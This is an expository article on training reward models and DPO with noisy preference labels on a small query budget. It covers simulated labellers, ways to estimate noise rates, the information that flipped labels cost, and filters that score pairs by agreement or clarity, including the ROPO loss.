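# Selecting Likely-Clean Preference Labels: Robust Preference Learning on a Fixed Query Budget

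## Preference labels, their errors and the query budget

Preference learning trains a system on comparisons between pairs of outputs, such as two robot behaviours or two language model answers. A person or another program labels the better one in each pair, and the system learns to produce outputs like it. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write as a formula. However, some labels are wrong, and each new label takes someone's time. Sample selection addresses both problems by training only on comparisons whose labels look correct, so that the system tolerates errors without needing more labels.

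In a simulated walking task, performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained a two-legged figure to walk from 500 comparisons between short clips of its own movement. A scripted labeller compared the clips using the simulator's true reward, then reversed a set share of its labels at random. The average return (the total true reward over one episode) was 749 with 10 per cent of the labels reversed, 490 with 20 per cent and 230 with 30 per cent. In separate runs with an error-free labeller, the same algorithm reached 877. Each average covers only five runs, and the runs differ a lot (the standard deviation at 20 per cent was 252), so the size of each drop is uncertain. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the 30 per cent result to 431, still no better than the result from 500 labels at 20 per cent.

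### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair is two behaviours or two responses shown together, with a label indicating which is better. A query is one request to a labeller to judge one pair. Most methods turn the labels into a training signal through a reward model, a network that scores behaviours or responses. For a clip of robot movement, the score R is the sum of the rewards the network assigns to each time step.

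The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, because the formula is equivalent to σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

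Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the reward model scores clip A at 5 and clip B at 2, it gives A a 95.3 per cent probability of being preferred. The loss is then 0.049 if the label names A and 3.049 if it names B.

A label's pull on the gap equals one minus the probability the model gave that label, which is 0.047 for a label for A and 0.953 for a label for B. The label for B therefore pulls about twenty times as hard. If it is a flip, meaning it names the worse item as the better one, it can cancel the pull of about twenty correct labels on equally clear pairs. The flip's large loss makes it harmful but also easy to spot, and much of sample selection relies on this.

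### Two training settings

In simulated control, labels usually arrive while the agent is still learning. The standard base for this online work is the algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) introduced in *PEBBLE*. It begins with no labels at all. An untrained agent flails, and clips of flailing give a labeller little to judge, so PEBBLE first rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited. After that a cycle starts:

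1. The algorithm picks a batch of clip pairs, by default those on which the reward model's prediction is closest to a coin toss.
2. A labeller judges them, and the reward model trains on the labels collected so far.
3. The algorithm recomputes the reward of all stored past experience with the updated model, since the old values are now out of date.
4. The agent practises against the new rewards until the next batch of queries is due.

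On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched an agent that had direct access to the true reward. Lee and colleagues also gave the labels themselves to teach a one-legged hopper to backflip with 50 queries and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200.

A wrong label shifts the reward model, which changes what the agent practises and therefore which clips are available for the next comparison. To bound part of the damage, Cheng and colleagues proved that if the learned reward is off by δ on average, the agent's estimate of long-run return is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the bound is 100δ. That is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

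Language models more often learn from a fixed dataset of comparisons that somebody gathered beforehand. The older procedure fits a reward model to the dataset and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (normally the same model before preference training). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability of each response y by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

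r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π is the language model in training and π_ref the reference model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Writing s(y) for the part that remains, the DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)).

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same derivation and says the method makes training simpler and more stable. For example, if β = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, the gap in s is 0.69 and the model gives the first response a two-thirds probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.41 if the label favors the first response and 1.10 if it favors the second.

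DPO has the same weakness as the reward model's loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived its gradient and found that each pair's weight grows with how badly the model misorders it. They consider this weighting important because a version without it made the language model degenerate. When the labels are correct, the extra weight goes to pairs the model has yet to learn, but once the model orders most pairs correctly, pairs with flipped labels receive it too. A fixed dataset keeps errors from affecting later queries, but the model still trains on the flipped labels in every pass.

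### What a small budget does to noise

Feedback efficiency is how well the trained system performs for a given number of queries. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, measures it by dividing the agent's true return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, and repeats this at several query budgets.

Label noise does more harm when the query budget is small, partly because it takes more labels to outweigh the errors. The noise rate, ε, is the share of labels that contradict a reference judgement, such as that of a known reward function or an expert. Suppose labellers who err independently settle one pair by majority vote. Being equally sure of the majority takes roughly three times as many votes at a noise rate of 20 per cent as at 10 per cent, and about nine times as many at 30 per cent. A reward model pools evidence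 across similar pairs instead of polling one pair repeatedly, so these ratios apply only loosely, but a budget of 500 queries provides few similar pairs to pool.

Having few labels also makes the wrong ones harder to detect. Detecting them requires an estimate of the correct label, and Cheng and colleagues observe that early in training the reward model has too little data to provide a reliable one. Online learning adds a further difficulty because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. A new pair may have a large loss because its label is wrong or because the reward model has not been trained on similar behaviour.

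Methods designed to learn more from each label can be harmed more by wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues tested three successors of PEBBLE, all designed for greater feedback efficiency, on the walking task. Their average returns over five noise rates were 211, 537 and 584, against 692 for plain PEBBLE. SURF scored lowest. It enlarges its dataset through data augmentation and semi-supervised learning, which may well multiply the label errors along with the data.

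### Simulated labellers

Most of the evidence on noisy preferences in control comes from scripted labellers, because a known reward function lets researchers count the errors exactly and run many trials quickly. The B-Pref script first checks whether to skip the pair, then whether to call a tie. If it does neither, it draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry model and reverses it with probability ε. Each named labeller changes one setting in this script.

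| Labeller | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total true reward |
| Mistake | Judges like the oracle, then reverses the label with probability 0.1 |
| Myopic | Discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the end of the clip dominates |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Skip | Gives no label when both totals are low |
| Stoc | Draws the label from the Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs often go either way |

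The thresholds for "close" and "low" rise with the agent's current performance. The myopic setting discounts early steps so heavily that the first step in a 50-step clip has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and an older method performed well with the oracle, equal and skip labellers but often did poorly with the mistake and Stoc labellers. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries even helped more than a full set of perfect labels. Declining to judge a doubtful pair evidently does much less harm than guessing.

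Only some of the scripts suit text. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) points out that readers do not usually judge an answer by its last lines, and that annotators are often not allowed to skip a pair or declare a tie. The paper keeps random flips and Bradley-Terry randomness, and adds a labeller that follows an inaccurate reward model, because other models now supply many of the labels.

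### Flips and close calls

The mistake and Stoc labellers both produce labels that favour the clip with the lower reward, but for different reasons. If people would split 60/40 on a pair, the Bradley-Terry model produces the minority label 40 per cent of the time because the two items are close, even when no one makes a mistake. Whether that label counts as an error depends on the reference judgement. It is a flipped label if the reference is a reward function that ranks every pair, but an ordinary draw if the reference is itself a probability.

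Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the two ingredients separately. If an error-free labeller would prefer A with probability p, and a mistake reverses the label with probability N, the recorded label names A with probability

p(1 − N) + (1 − p)N.

When 10 per cent of labels are reversed (N = 10 per cent), the close pair's 60/40 split becomes 58/42, and a clear pair's 95/5 split becomes 86/14. Reversals account for one in seven minority labels on the close pair and about two in three on the clear pair. A minority label is therefore good evidence of a mistake only when the pair is clear.

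If a selector discarded every minority label on the 60/40 pair, the remaining votes would be unanimous, and the cross-entropy loss would keep widening the gap between two nearly equal items. PEBBLE makes this problem more common by querying uncertain pairs. In the B-Pref experiments, the equal labeller declared more ties when the algorithm picked uncertain pairs than when it picked pairs at random.

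The kind of noise mainly affects how much a selector can recover, and seems to matter less for the harm done to a language model. Gao and colleagues compared their three kinds of noise at equal rates and found no significant difference in the trained model's quality. They counted any disagreement with their reference reward model as an error.

With human labellers, slips are hard to separate from other causes of disagreement. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the hopper to backflip, using 100 labels. Nearly 40 per cent of the labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. Some of these were surely slips, and others may reflect close pairs or a different idea of a good backflip.

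### Defences, and the small-loss rule

Research on image classification had produced a large stock of defences against wrong labels before preference learning took them up. Work on preferences commonly sorts them into four families:

- Robust architectures add a component to the network that models how true labels turn into wrong ones.
- Robust regularisation restrains the network from fitting individual examples too closely.
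- Robust losses alter the training objective so that wrong labels do less harm, and keep every pair.
- Sample selection trains on a subset of the labelled pairs, chosen because their labels look correct.

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) lists a fifth family, loss adjustment, which includes label correction (changing a suspect label instead of discarding the example).

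Selection needs some way to tell which labels look correct, and the most common one is based on a finding about how networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers after replacing between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the networks still fitted their training labels poorly, then fell as they fitted the random ones. Correct labels share patterns, so their gradients add up from the first steps of training. The gradients from random errors largely cancel because the errors have no pattern in common, and the network can fit them only by memorising examples one at a time, which takes longer. Networks do eventually fit these errors, and Song and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted training sets with any share of corrupted labels.

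For part of training, wrong labels thus tend to have larger losses than right ones. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) used this in *Co-teaching*, whose small-loss rule treats the examples that the current model fits well as probably clean and trains only on those. They kept every example at the start, when the losses carry little information. Over the first ten passes through the data, they reduced the kept share to one minus the noise rate, to drop the wrong labels before the network could memorise them.

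The rule fits preference pairs less well. Both studies used image collections of 50,000 or more training examples, and a reward model with 500 labels has far less data from which to learn a pattern before it starts memorising. The argument also assumes that errors are irregular, but a myopic labeller errs consistently, and a network can learn those errors early, as it would any other pattern. Li and colleagues found that when errors depended on features of the clips, RIME, itself a sample-selection method, performed much worse in some settings and often fell behind algorithms with no defence against label errors. The cutoff in Co-teaching also depends on the noise rate. Han and colleagues knew that rate exactly because they had corrupted the labels themselves, an advantage that users of real preference data lack.

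## Estimating the noise rate and what it costs in labels

Anyone who filters labels needs a rough idea of how many are wrong. A filter that removes too few leaves flipped labels in the training set, and one that removes too many wastes answers already collected. With real data, estimating the noise rate ε requires extra judgements on some of the pairs, either from an expert or from a second ordinary labeller. Both use queries, which should be counted in the budget.

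### Relabelling a random sample

In an audit, an expert rejudges a random sample of the labelled pairs without seeing the recorded labels. If the expert disagrees with 30 labels out of 100, the estimated noise rate is 30 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 9 points, so the true rate probably lies between 21 and 39 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

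*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, contains a small audit of this kind, though of classifications rather than preferences. An expert relabelled 120 of 1,200 comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 14 of them, or 12 per cent. Eleven of the 14 came from the 39 comments on which the crowd had split. The expert disagreed with individual crowd workers about 15 per cent of the time. An audit should therefore check the labels that training will use, whether single judgements or majority votes.

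The sample also has to be random. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro to audit the test labels of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Gemini marked 18.4 per cent of the labels as wrong among randomly chosen pairs, and 31.5 per cent among pairs that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Auditing only the flagged pairs would have overstated the noise rate by about 70 per cent.

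Experts make mistakes too. If an expert errs on a share e of pairs, independently of the original labeller, the two disagree at rate

d = ε + e − 2εe, which gives ε = (d − e) / (1 − 2e).

A 30 per cent disagreement with an expert who errs 5 per cent of the time implies a noise rate of 28 per cent. A single judge may be much less reliable than this expert. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that single raters had a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, where 1 is perfect. Moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and good reliability took about nine. With a panel of three as the reference, a 100-pair audit requires 300 judgements.

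Relabelling 100 pairs is a negligible expense for a language-model dataset with more than 100,000 pairs. In simulated control with a budget of 500 queries, it uses a fifth of the budget even if an expert label costs no more than an ordinary one, and all of it if an expert label costs five times as much. The relabelled pairs can still be used for training or for testing the filter.

### Comparing two ordinary labellers

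Two ordinary labellers can replace the expert if they judge the same pairs independently. Suppose each errs at the same rate ε. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

d = 2ε(1 − ε), which gives ε = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

A disagreement rate of 32 per cent therefore implies a noise rate of 20 per cent. If the pairs already have one label each, the check needs one more ordinary label per pair. It is less precise than an expert audit when the noise is heavy. With 100 pairs, a disagreement rate of 32 per cent is compatible with noise rates from about 13 to 29 per cent. At 42 per cent disagreement, the central estimate of the noise rate is 30 per cent, but the margin of error on the disagreement rate extends past 50 per cent, where the formula has no solution. Such a sample shows little except that the noise rate exceeds 20 per cent.

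The estimate is only slightly off when the labellers have different error rates. If one errs 10 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, they disagree on 34 per cent of pairs, and the formula gives an error rate of 22 per cent, when the true average is 20. With three or more labellers, each one's accuracy can be estimated separately. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) credits this approach to an early model by Dawid and Skene.

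Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. When both labellers prefer the longer answer regardless of its quality, they agree on the wrong label, so the error does not count towards d. Uneven difficulty also lowers the estimate. If labellers make no mistakes on half the pairs and err 40 per cent of the time on the other half, the average noise rate is 20 per cent, but they disagree on only 24 per cent of pairs and the formula gives 14 per cent.

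Shared mistakes are even more likely when the same person labels a pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Applying the formula to the other 32 per cent gives a noise rate of 20 per cent, but the true rate may be higher because a participant's bias can cause the same error both times. Many of the reversals were probably close calls. When participants had first rated one answer only slightly better, they chose the same answer again in 17 of 29 cases.

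The reference judgement can be just as unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search started from ratings that differed, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate, but the cases suggest that it would be useful to have the expert judge some audit pairs twice.

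### Published noise rates

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier work and summarised them as 20 to 40 per cent. Newer estimates mostly fall in the same range, though they check the labels against different references. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and counted the labels that disagreed with its predictions. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored answers from 17 language models, with the preferences of an independently trained reward model.

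| Labels | Reference judgement | Share contradicted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, MT-Bench questions | Human judgements | 19–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| AI labellers, five datasets | Mostly human labels | 15–41% | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward models, four datasets | Mostly human labels | 21–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| People, HH-RLHF | Reward model trained on the same labels | 25% | *RLTHF* |
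| People, Reddit summaries | Reward model trained on the same labels | 20% | *RLTHF* |
| GPT-4, UltraFeedback | Human judgements | 32–41% | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| GPT-4, UltraFeedback | Independent reward model | About 25% | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
| People, HH-RLHF test set | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | *First-Order In-Context Shapley* |

All of these references make errors, so the shares include their mistakes as well as the labellers'. If the reward model in *RLTHF* errs on 10 per cent of pairs, independently of the labellers, its 25 per cent disagreement with the HH-RLHF labels implies a label error rate of about 19 per cent. Reversing the contradicted labels before DPO training raised the trained model's win rate against its starting model from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent on HH-RLHF, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. On Reddit summaries, the gain was less than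 one percentage point.

The estimated noise rate also depends on the AI judge. When two other models re-examined the pairs in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, any two of the three judges agreed on only 60 to 68 per cent of them, mainly because some required stronger evidence than others to call a label wrong. Published figures also differ in whether they compare labels with a reference or compare two ordinary labellers. If two ordinary labellers disagree on 37 per cent of pairs, the noise rate is about 25 per cent.

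Human labels for robot control can be far noisier. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that they contradicted the true reward on 60 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 55 per cent in another.

### How noise lowers the win rate

Gao and colleagues also measured how much a given noise rate harms a language model. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in dialogue, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on real preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller T5 model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses to each prompt, and they grouped these at random into four pairs.

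They then labelled the pairs at noise rates from 5 to 50 per cent, using each of their three simulated labellers. After DPO training they computed the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher than the original model's.

Below 30 per cent noise, each further 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the original model more often than not at 45 per cent noise, and fell behind only at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information.

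Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, which helps explain the slow start. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained a reward model on repeated labels for one pair. The probability it gave the better response settled near 80 per cent when 20 per cent of the labels were flipped, and near 60 per cent when 40 per cent were flipped. Given enough labels, the model still ranks the responses correctly. Gao and colleagues used up to 370,000 pairs for the summaries, so their gentle decline is a poor guide to what happens with 500 pairs.

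Newer models show a similar but milder bend. Wang and colleagues trained two recent models with DPO on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries, with GPT-5 as the judge. Averaged over the four model-dataset combinations, the win rate was 77 per cent with no added flips, 70 with 20 per cent added and 60 with 40 per cent added. They note that the original labels already contain errors. If the starting noise rate was 25 per cent, the total noise rates were 25, 35 and 45 per cent. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a shallower decline on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, from 59.3 per cent at 20 per cent flips to 56.8 at 30 and 53.4 at 40. Errors concentrated on close pairs harmed DPO as much as random flips at the same rate.

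However, the overall rate is a poor predictor when errors cluster in one kind of pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scored each pair on features such as response length and reversed every label above a threshold. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, flipping 10 per cent of labels this way cut the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 87 to 34 per cent. Like a myopic labeller's errors, these form a pattern that a model can learn. An audit should therefore record both how many pairs the expert disagrees on and what kinds of pairs they are.

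### What random flips cost in labels

The cost of random flips can be expressed as a loss of labels. Suppose people would prefer A to B with probability p. With flips at rate ε, Li and colleagues' formula for the recorded label simplifies to

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With flips, a small change in p changes q by only 1 − 2ε times that amount. For close pairs, flips barely affect the label's variance, q(1 − q), which is near its maximum of one quarter with or without them. The information a label gives about p is the square of the rate at which q changes with p, divided by this variance, so flips multiply the information by about (1 − 2ε)². Therefore, n noisy labels carry roughly as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

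| Noise rate | Value per label | Clean-label value of 500 labels | Labels needed to match 500 clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 320 | 781 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 180 | 1,389 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 80 | 3,125 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 20 | 12,500 |

A label is worth one ninth as much at a noise rate of 40 per cent, the top of the published range, as at 20 per cent, the bottom. Looking up a typical noise rate is therefore no substitute for measuring it. Labels on clear pairs lose even more information than the table shows. If people would split 95/5 on a pair, flipping 10 per cent of the labels leaves each with about 25 per cent of its information, compared with 64 per cent in the table.

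Published bounds contain the same factor. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analysed a version of DPO whose loss corrects for random flips. It needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to guarantee the same quality as DPO on clean labels. The proof assumes a simple (log-linear) language model, training responses that cover the relevant range, and a known flip rate. In practice, Ray Chowdhury et al. suggest tuning the flip rate by cross-validation.

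That result shows how many labels are enough, but a better method might need fewer. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) proves a lower bound on the error of any method when a privacy mechanism flips labels at random with a known probability, which is mathematically the same problem. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) derives error bounds for reward models and DPO that grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), the same factor as in the lower bound. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

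Zhou and colleagues also considered an adversary who inspects the data and chooses which labels to change. In that case, their error bound contains a term that does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the conversion into clean labels applies only to random flips.

Cheng and colleagues' results on the walking task loosely fit the calculation. Training on 1,000 labels with 30 per cent noise, equivalent by the calculation to 160 clean labels, did slightly worse than training on 500 labels with 20 per cent noise, equivalent to 180. The match may be partly luck, because their method already filters labels and its runs varied widely.

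### When discarding labels pays

Suppose a filter keeps a share k of the labels (the selection rate) and a share ε′ of those kept are still wrong. The kept labels are worth

k(1 − 2ε′)² × n,

compared with (1 − 2ε)² × n for training on everything. At 30 per cent noise, a perfect filter keeps 70 per cent of the labels with no errors left, so it retains 0.70n against 0.16n without a filter.

A less accurate filter can still help a great deal at that noise rate. A filter that removes two-thirds of the flips and a tenth of the correct labels would keep 73 per cent of the data at 14 per cent noise, worth 0.38n. At 10 per cent noise, the same filter yields 0.72n, a small gain over the 0.64n available without filtering. If it removed a fifth of the correct labels, it would yield 0.63n, slightly worse than no filter.

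Even if every remaining label is correct, filtering also helps only if k, the fraction of labels kept, exceeds (1 − 2ε)². The filter can therefore discard up to 84 per cent of the labels at 30 per cent noise, but only up to 36 per cent at 10 per cent noise.

When queries are scarce, the labels used up by an audit can outweigh the gain from filtering. Suppose 100 of 500 queries go on second labels for estimating the noise, ignoring whatever those labels add to training. At 30 per cent noise, the filter that loses a tenth of the correct labels turns the other 400 into the equivalent of 154 clean labels, compared with 80 from all 500 unfiltered. At 10 per cent noise, the figures are 286 and 320, so it is better to skip the audit and the filter. A pilot audit of about 30 pairs with a reliable expert would usually be enough to distinguish the two noise rates.

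These figures are idealised because the kept pairs are not a random sample. A filter that relies on the current model tends to keep pairs the model already orders correctly, which are the least useful for training, and to discard correct labels that contradict the model's predictions. The remaining flips are not random either, since they are the ones that fit the model's predictions. They may act more like the adversary's changes, whose effect extra labels cannot remove. A filter can also fail to lower the error rate. Gao and colleagues tried one that removed over half the pairs but left the share of random flips unchanged, which by this calculation halves the value of the data.

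## Scoring pairs: which labels look wrong

A filter chooses which labelled pairs to keep by scoring each one. An agreement score measures how well the recorded label fits a model's prediction. A clarity score measures how far apart the model places the two items, regardless of the label. Both are called "confidence", but only an agreement score can identify a randomly flipped label.

### Agreement and clarity

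Let m be the model's score for the item that the label names as better, minus its score for the other item. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label has probability σ(m) and loss −ln σ(m). The loss is an agreement score, since it grows as m becomes more negative. Clarity depends only on the size of m and is commonly expressed as σ(|m|), the probability that the model gives to whichever item it ranks higher.

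Suppose a model ranks four pairs correctly, with a gap of 3 on the two clear pairs and 0.4 on the two close ones.

| Pair and label | m | Probability of the label | Loss | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 95% |
| Clear, flipped | −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 95% |
| Close, correct | 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 | 60% |
| Close, flipped | −0.4 | 40% | 0.91 | 60% |

A filter that drops every label with a loss above 0.69 (a probability below 50 per cent) removes both flips. A filter that requires a clarity of 80 per cent removes both close pairs but keeps the clear flip, the most damaging label of the four.

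The agreement filter works here because the model ranks all four pairs correctly. If its gap on the close pairs were −0.4 instead of 0.4, the two losses would swap, and the filter would drop the correct label and keep the flipped one. On the clear pairs, the gap would have to be wrong by more than 3 for this to happen.

Weak disagreement is also weak evidence of a flip. Suppose a share ε of labels are flipped at random, and the model gives a label probability P without having trained on it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the label is right at

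(1 − ε)P / ((1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P)).

At 20 per cent noise, the label on the clear flip has a 17 per cent chance of being right, but the label on the close flip has a 73 per cent chance. Dropping every label like the one on the close flip would therefore remove more correct labels than flipped ones. A label is more likely wrong than right only when P is below the noise rate. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) weights each pair by the estimated probability that its label is correct instead of applying a cutoff, so pairs with doubtful labels count for less in training.

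Some scores combine whether a label matches the model's ranking with how clear the pair is. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* prioritizes "high-confidence pairs", meaning those with larger reward margins. If the margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, as in DPO, it is large only when the label matches the model's ranking and the two scores are far apart.

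Clarity does not depend on the label, so an algorithm can compute it before querying a pair. PEBBLE does this and by default queries the least clear pairs, because it can learn the most from their labels. A clarity filter based on the same reward model would then discard many of the labels PEBBLE had just collected.

### A test of clarity filtering

Gao and colleagues tried a clarity filter on their simulated labels, keeping only pairs whose confidence, σ(r(A) − r(B)), was above a threshold. Here r is the score from the large T5 model that also defined which labels were correct. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so A must be the response that the T5 model scored higher, regardless of the label. If A had been the response named by the label, the same threshold would have removed every wrong label and no correct ones.

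The filter did not reduce the rate of random flips because they are equally likely on clear and close pairs. At every threshold, filtering shrank the dataset but left the noise rate the same.

The filter did reduce errors from the other two labellers, which err mostly on close pairs. Gao and colleagues controlled the Bradley-Terry labeller's noise rate by dividing the score gap by a temperature, which was 0.53 for 20 per cent noise on the dialogue task. At that setting the labeller errs 45 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 7 per cent when the gap is 1.39, the smallest that passes a threshold of 0.8. The labeller that follows an inaccurate reward model behaves similarly, because a small inaccuracy can reverse a close pair but not a clear one.

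With these two labellers, a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate on both tasks at every noise rate, even though it removed over half the pairs. At 0.99, the win rate fell in every case. That threshold requires a gap of 4.6, and too few pairs had a gap that large.

Two conditions made the filter look better than it would on a small budget. It used the exact scores that defined the correct labels, which a real filter would have to estimate. The summarisation dataset was also large enough to lose half its pairs. With a budget of 500 labels, the same threshold could leave fewer than 250.

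### Why DPO's loss separates flips poorly

An agreement score can detect random flips, but the model that supplies it is usually trained on the same noisy labels. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this weakens the DPO loss as a score. With enough data, DPO learns the split in the recorded labels, which random flips pull towards 50/50. With 30 per cent of labels flipped at random, a 60/40 split becomes 54/46.

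Suppose one such pair has a correct label and another has a flipped label. At its optimum, the model gives the correct label a probability of 54 per cent and the flipped one 46 per cent, so the losses are 0.62 and 0.78. If the model's probability is 4 percentage points too low for the correct label and 4 points too high for the flipped one, both probabilities are 50 per cent and the losses are equal. The correct label is therefore certain to have the smaller loss only if the model is less than 4 points from its optimum on both pairs.

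In general, the largest error δ that still guarantees the right order must satisfy

δ < (1 − 2ε)/2 × (p₁ + p₂ − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who would choose the better response in each pair. When both pairs are equally clear, the limits are as follows.

| Noise rate | 60/40 pairs | 80/20 pairs | 95/5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 24 points | 36 points |
| 20% | 6 points | 18 points | 27 points |
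| 30% | 4 points | 12 points | 18 points |
| 40% | 2 points | 6 points | 9 points |

Liang and colleagues consider 4 points a hard requirement for a model still in training, which is when their filter has to work. But this limit is for the worst case, and a model that is 10 points off can still give most flips the larger loss because its errors are not always in the harmful direction.

The theorem makes the problem easier by counting a label as correct only if it matches the majority's choice. On a pair that splits annotators 60/40, an honest minority label has the same loss as a flipped label, so no agreement score can distinguish them.

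### A loss that down-weights strong disagreement

The remedy in *ROPO* adds a second term to the DPO loss, equal to 1 − σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label. Take the 60/40 pair at 30 per cent noise again, and let P be the model's probability for the better response. The term averages

0.54(1 − P) + 0.46P = 0.54 − 0.08P,

which is lowest at P = 1. The DPO loss on the same labels is lowest at P = 0.54. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better response keeps its majority and the new term's optimum stays at 100 per cent. Liang and colleagues prove that a model trained on this term alone may be up to 50 points from its optimum and still give the flipped label the larger loss, whatever the noise rate.

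Being within 50 points of 100 per cent means ranking the better response higher. Any model that does so for both pairs also gives the flipped pair the larger DPO loss. Both losses always fall as the label's probability rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order for any one model. The new loss can help a filter only by changing the trained model. It pushes predictions away from 50 per cent, where a small error can reverse the order.

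The full loss is

4α/(1 + α)² × [DPO loss + α(1 − σ(m))],

where α sets the strength of the second term. Liang and colleagues used α = 14 in their main experiments. They kept some of the DPO loss because it leads to less extreme probabilities, which they think might protect minority preferences.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the weight that each label receives. Under DPO the weight is 1 − σ(m), so it rises with disagreement. Under the new loss it peaks when the model gives the label a probability of about 46 per cent, then falls as the disagreement grows. For the four example pairs, the weights are:

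| Pair and label | DPO | New loss, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Clear, flipped | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Close, correct | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Close, flipped | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The clear flip has 20 times as much influence as the clear correct label under DPO, but only 2.3 times as much under the new loss. But close pairs now have the most influence, whether or not their labels are right. The new term also treats a 60/40 preference as if it were unanimous.

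### How many flips the loss finds

Liang and colleagues checked the theory by training the language model Llama-2-7B on the Reddit summaries with each loss. Among the fifth of training pairs with the largest losses, about 60 per cent had flipped labels under the new loss, compared with 34 per cent under DPO. Under DPO, the losses of clean and flipped pairs also moved closer together from the first pass through the data to the second, as they would if the model were memorising the flips.

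The paper does not give the noise rate for this measurement, but it was presumably 20 per cent. Liang and colleagues added flips at rates of 20 and 40 per cent, and at 40 per cent even a random fifth of the pairs would contain more flips than they found using the DPO loss.

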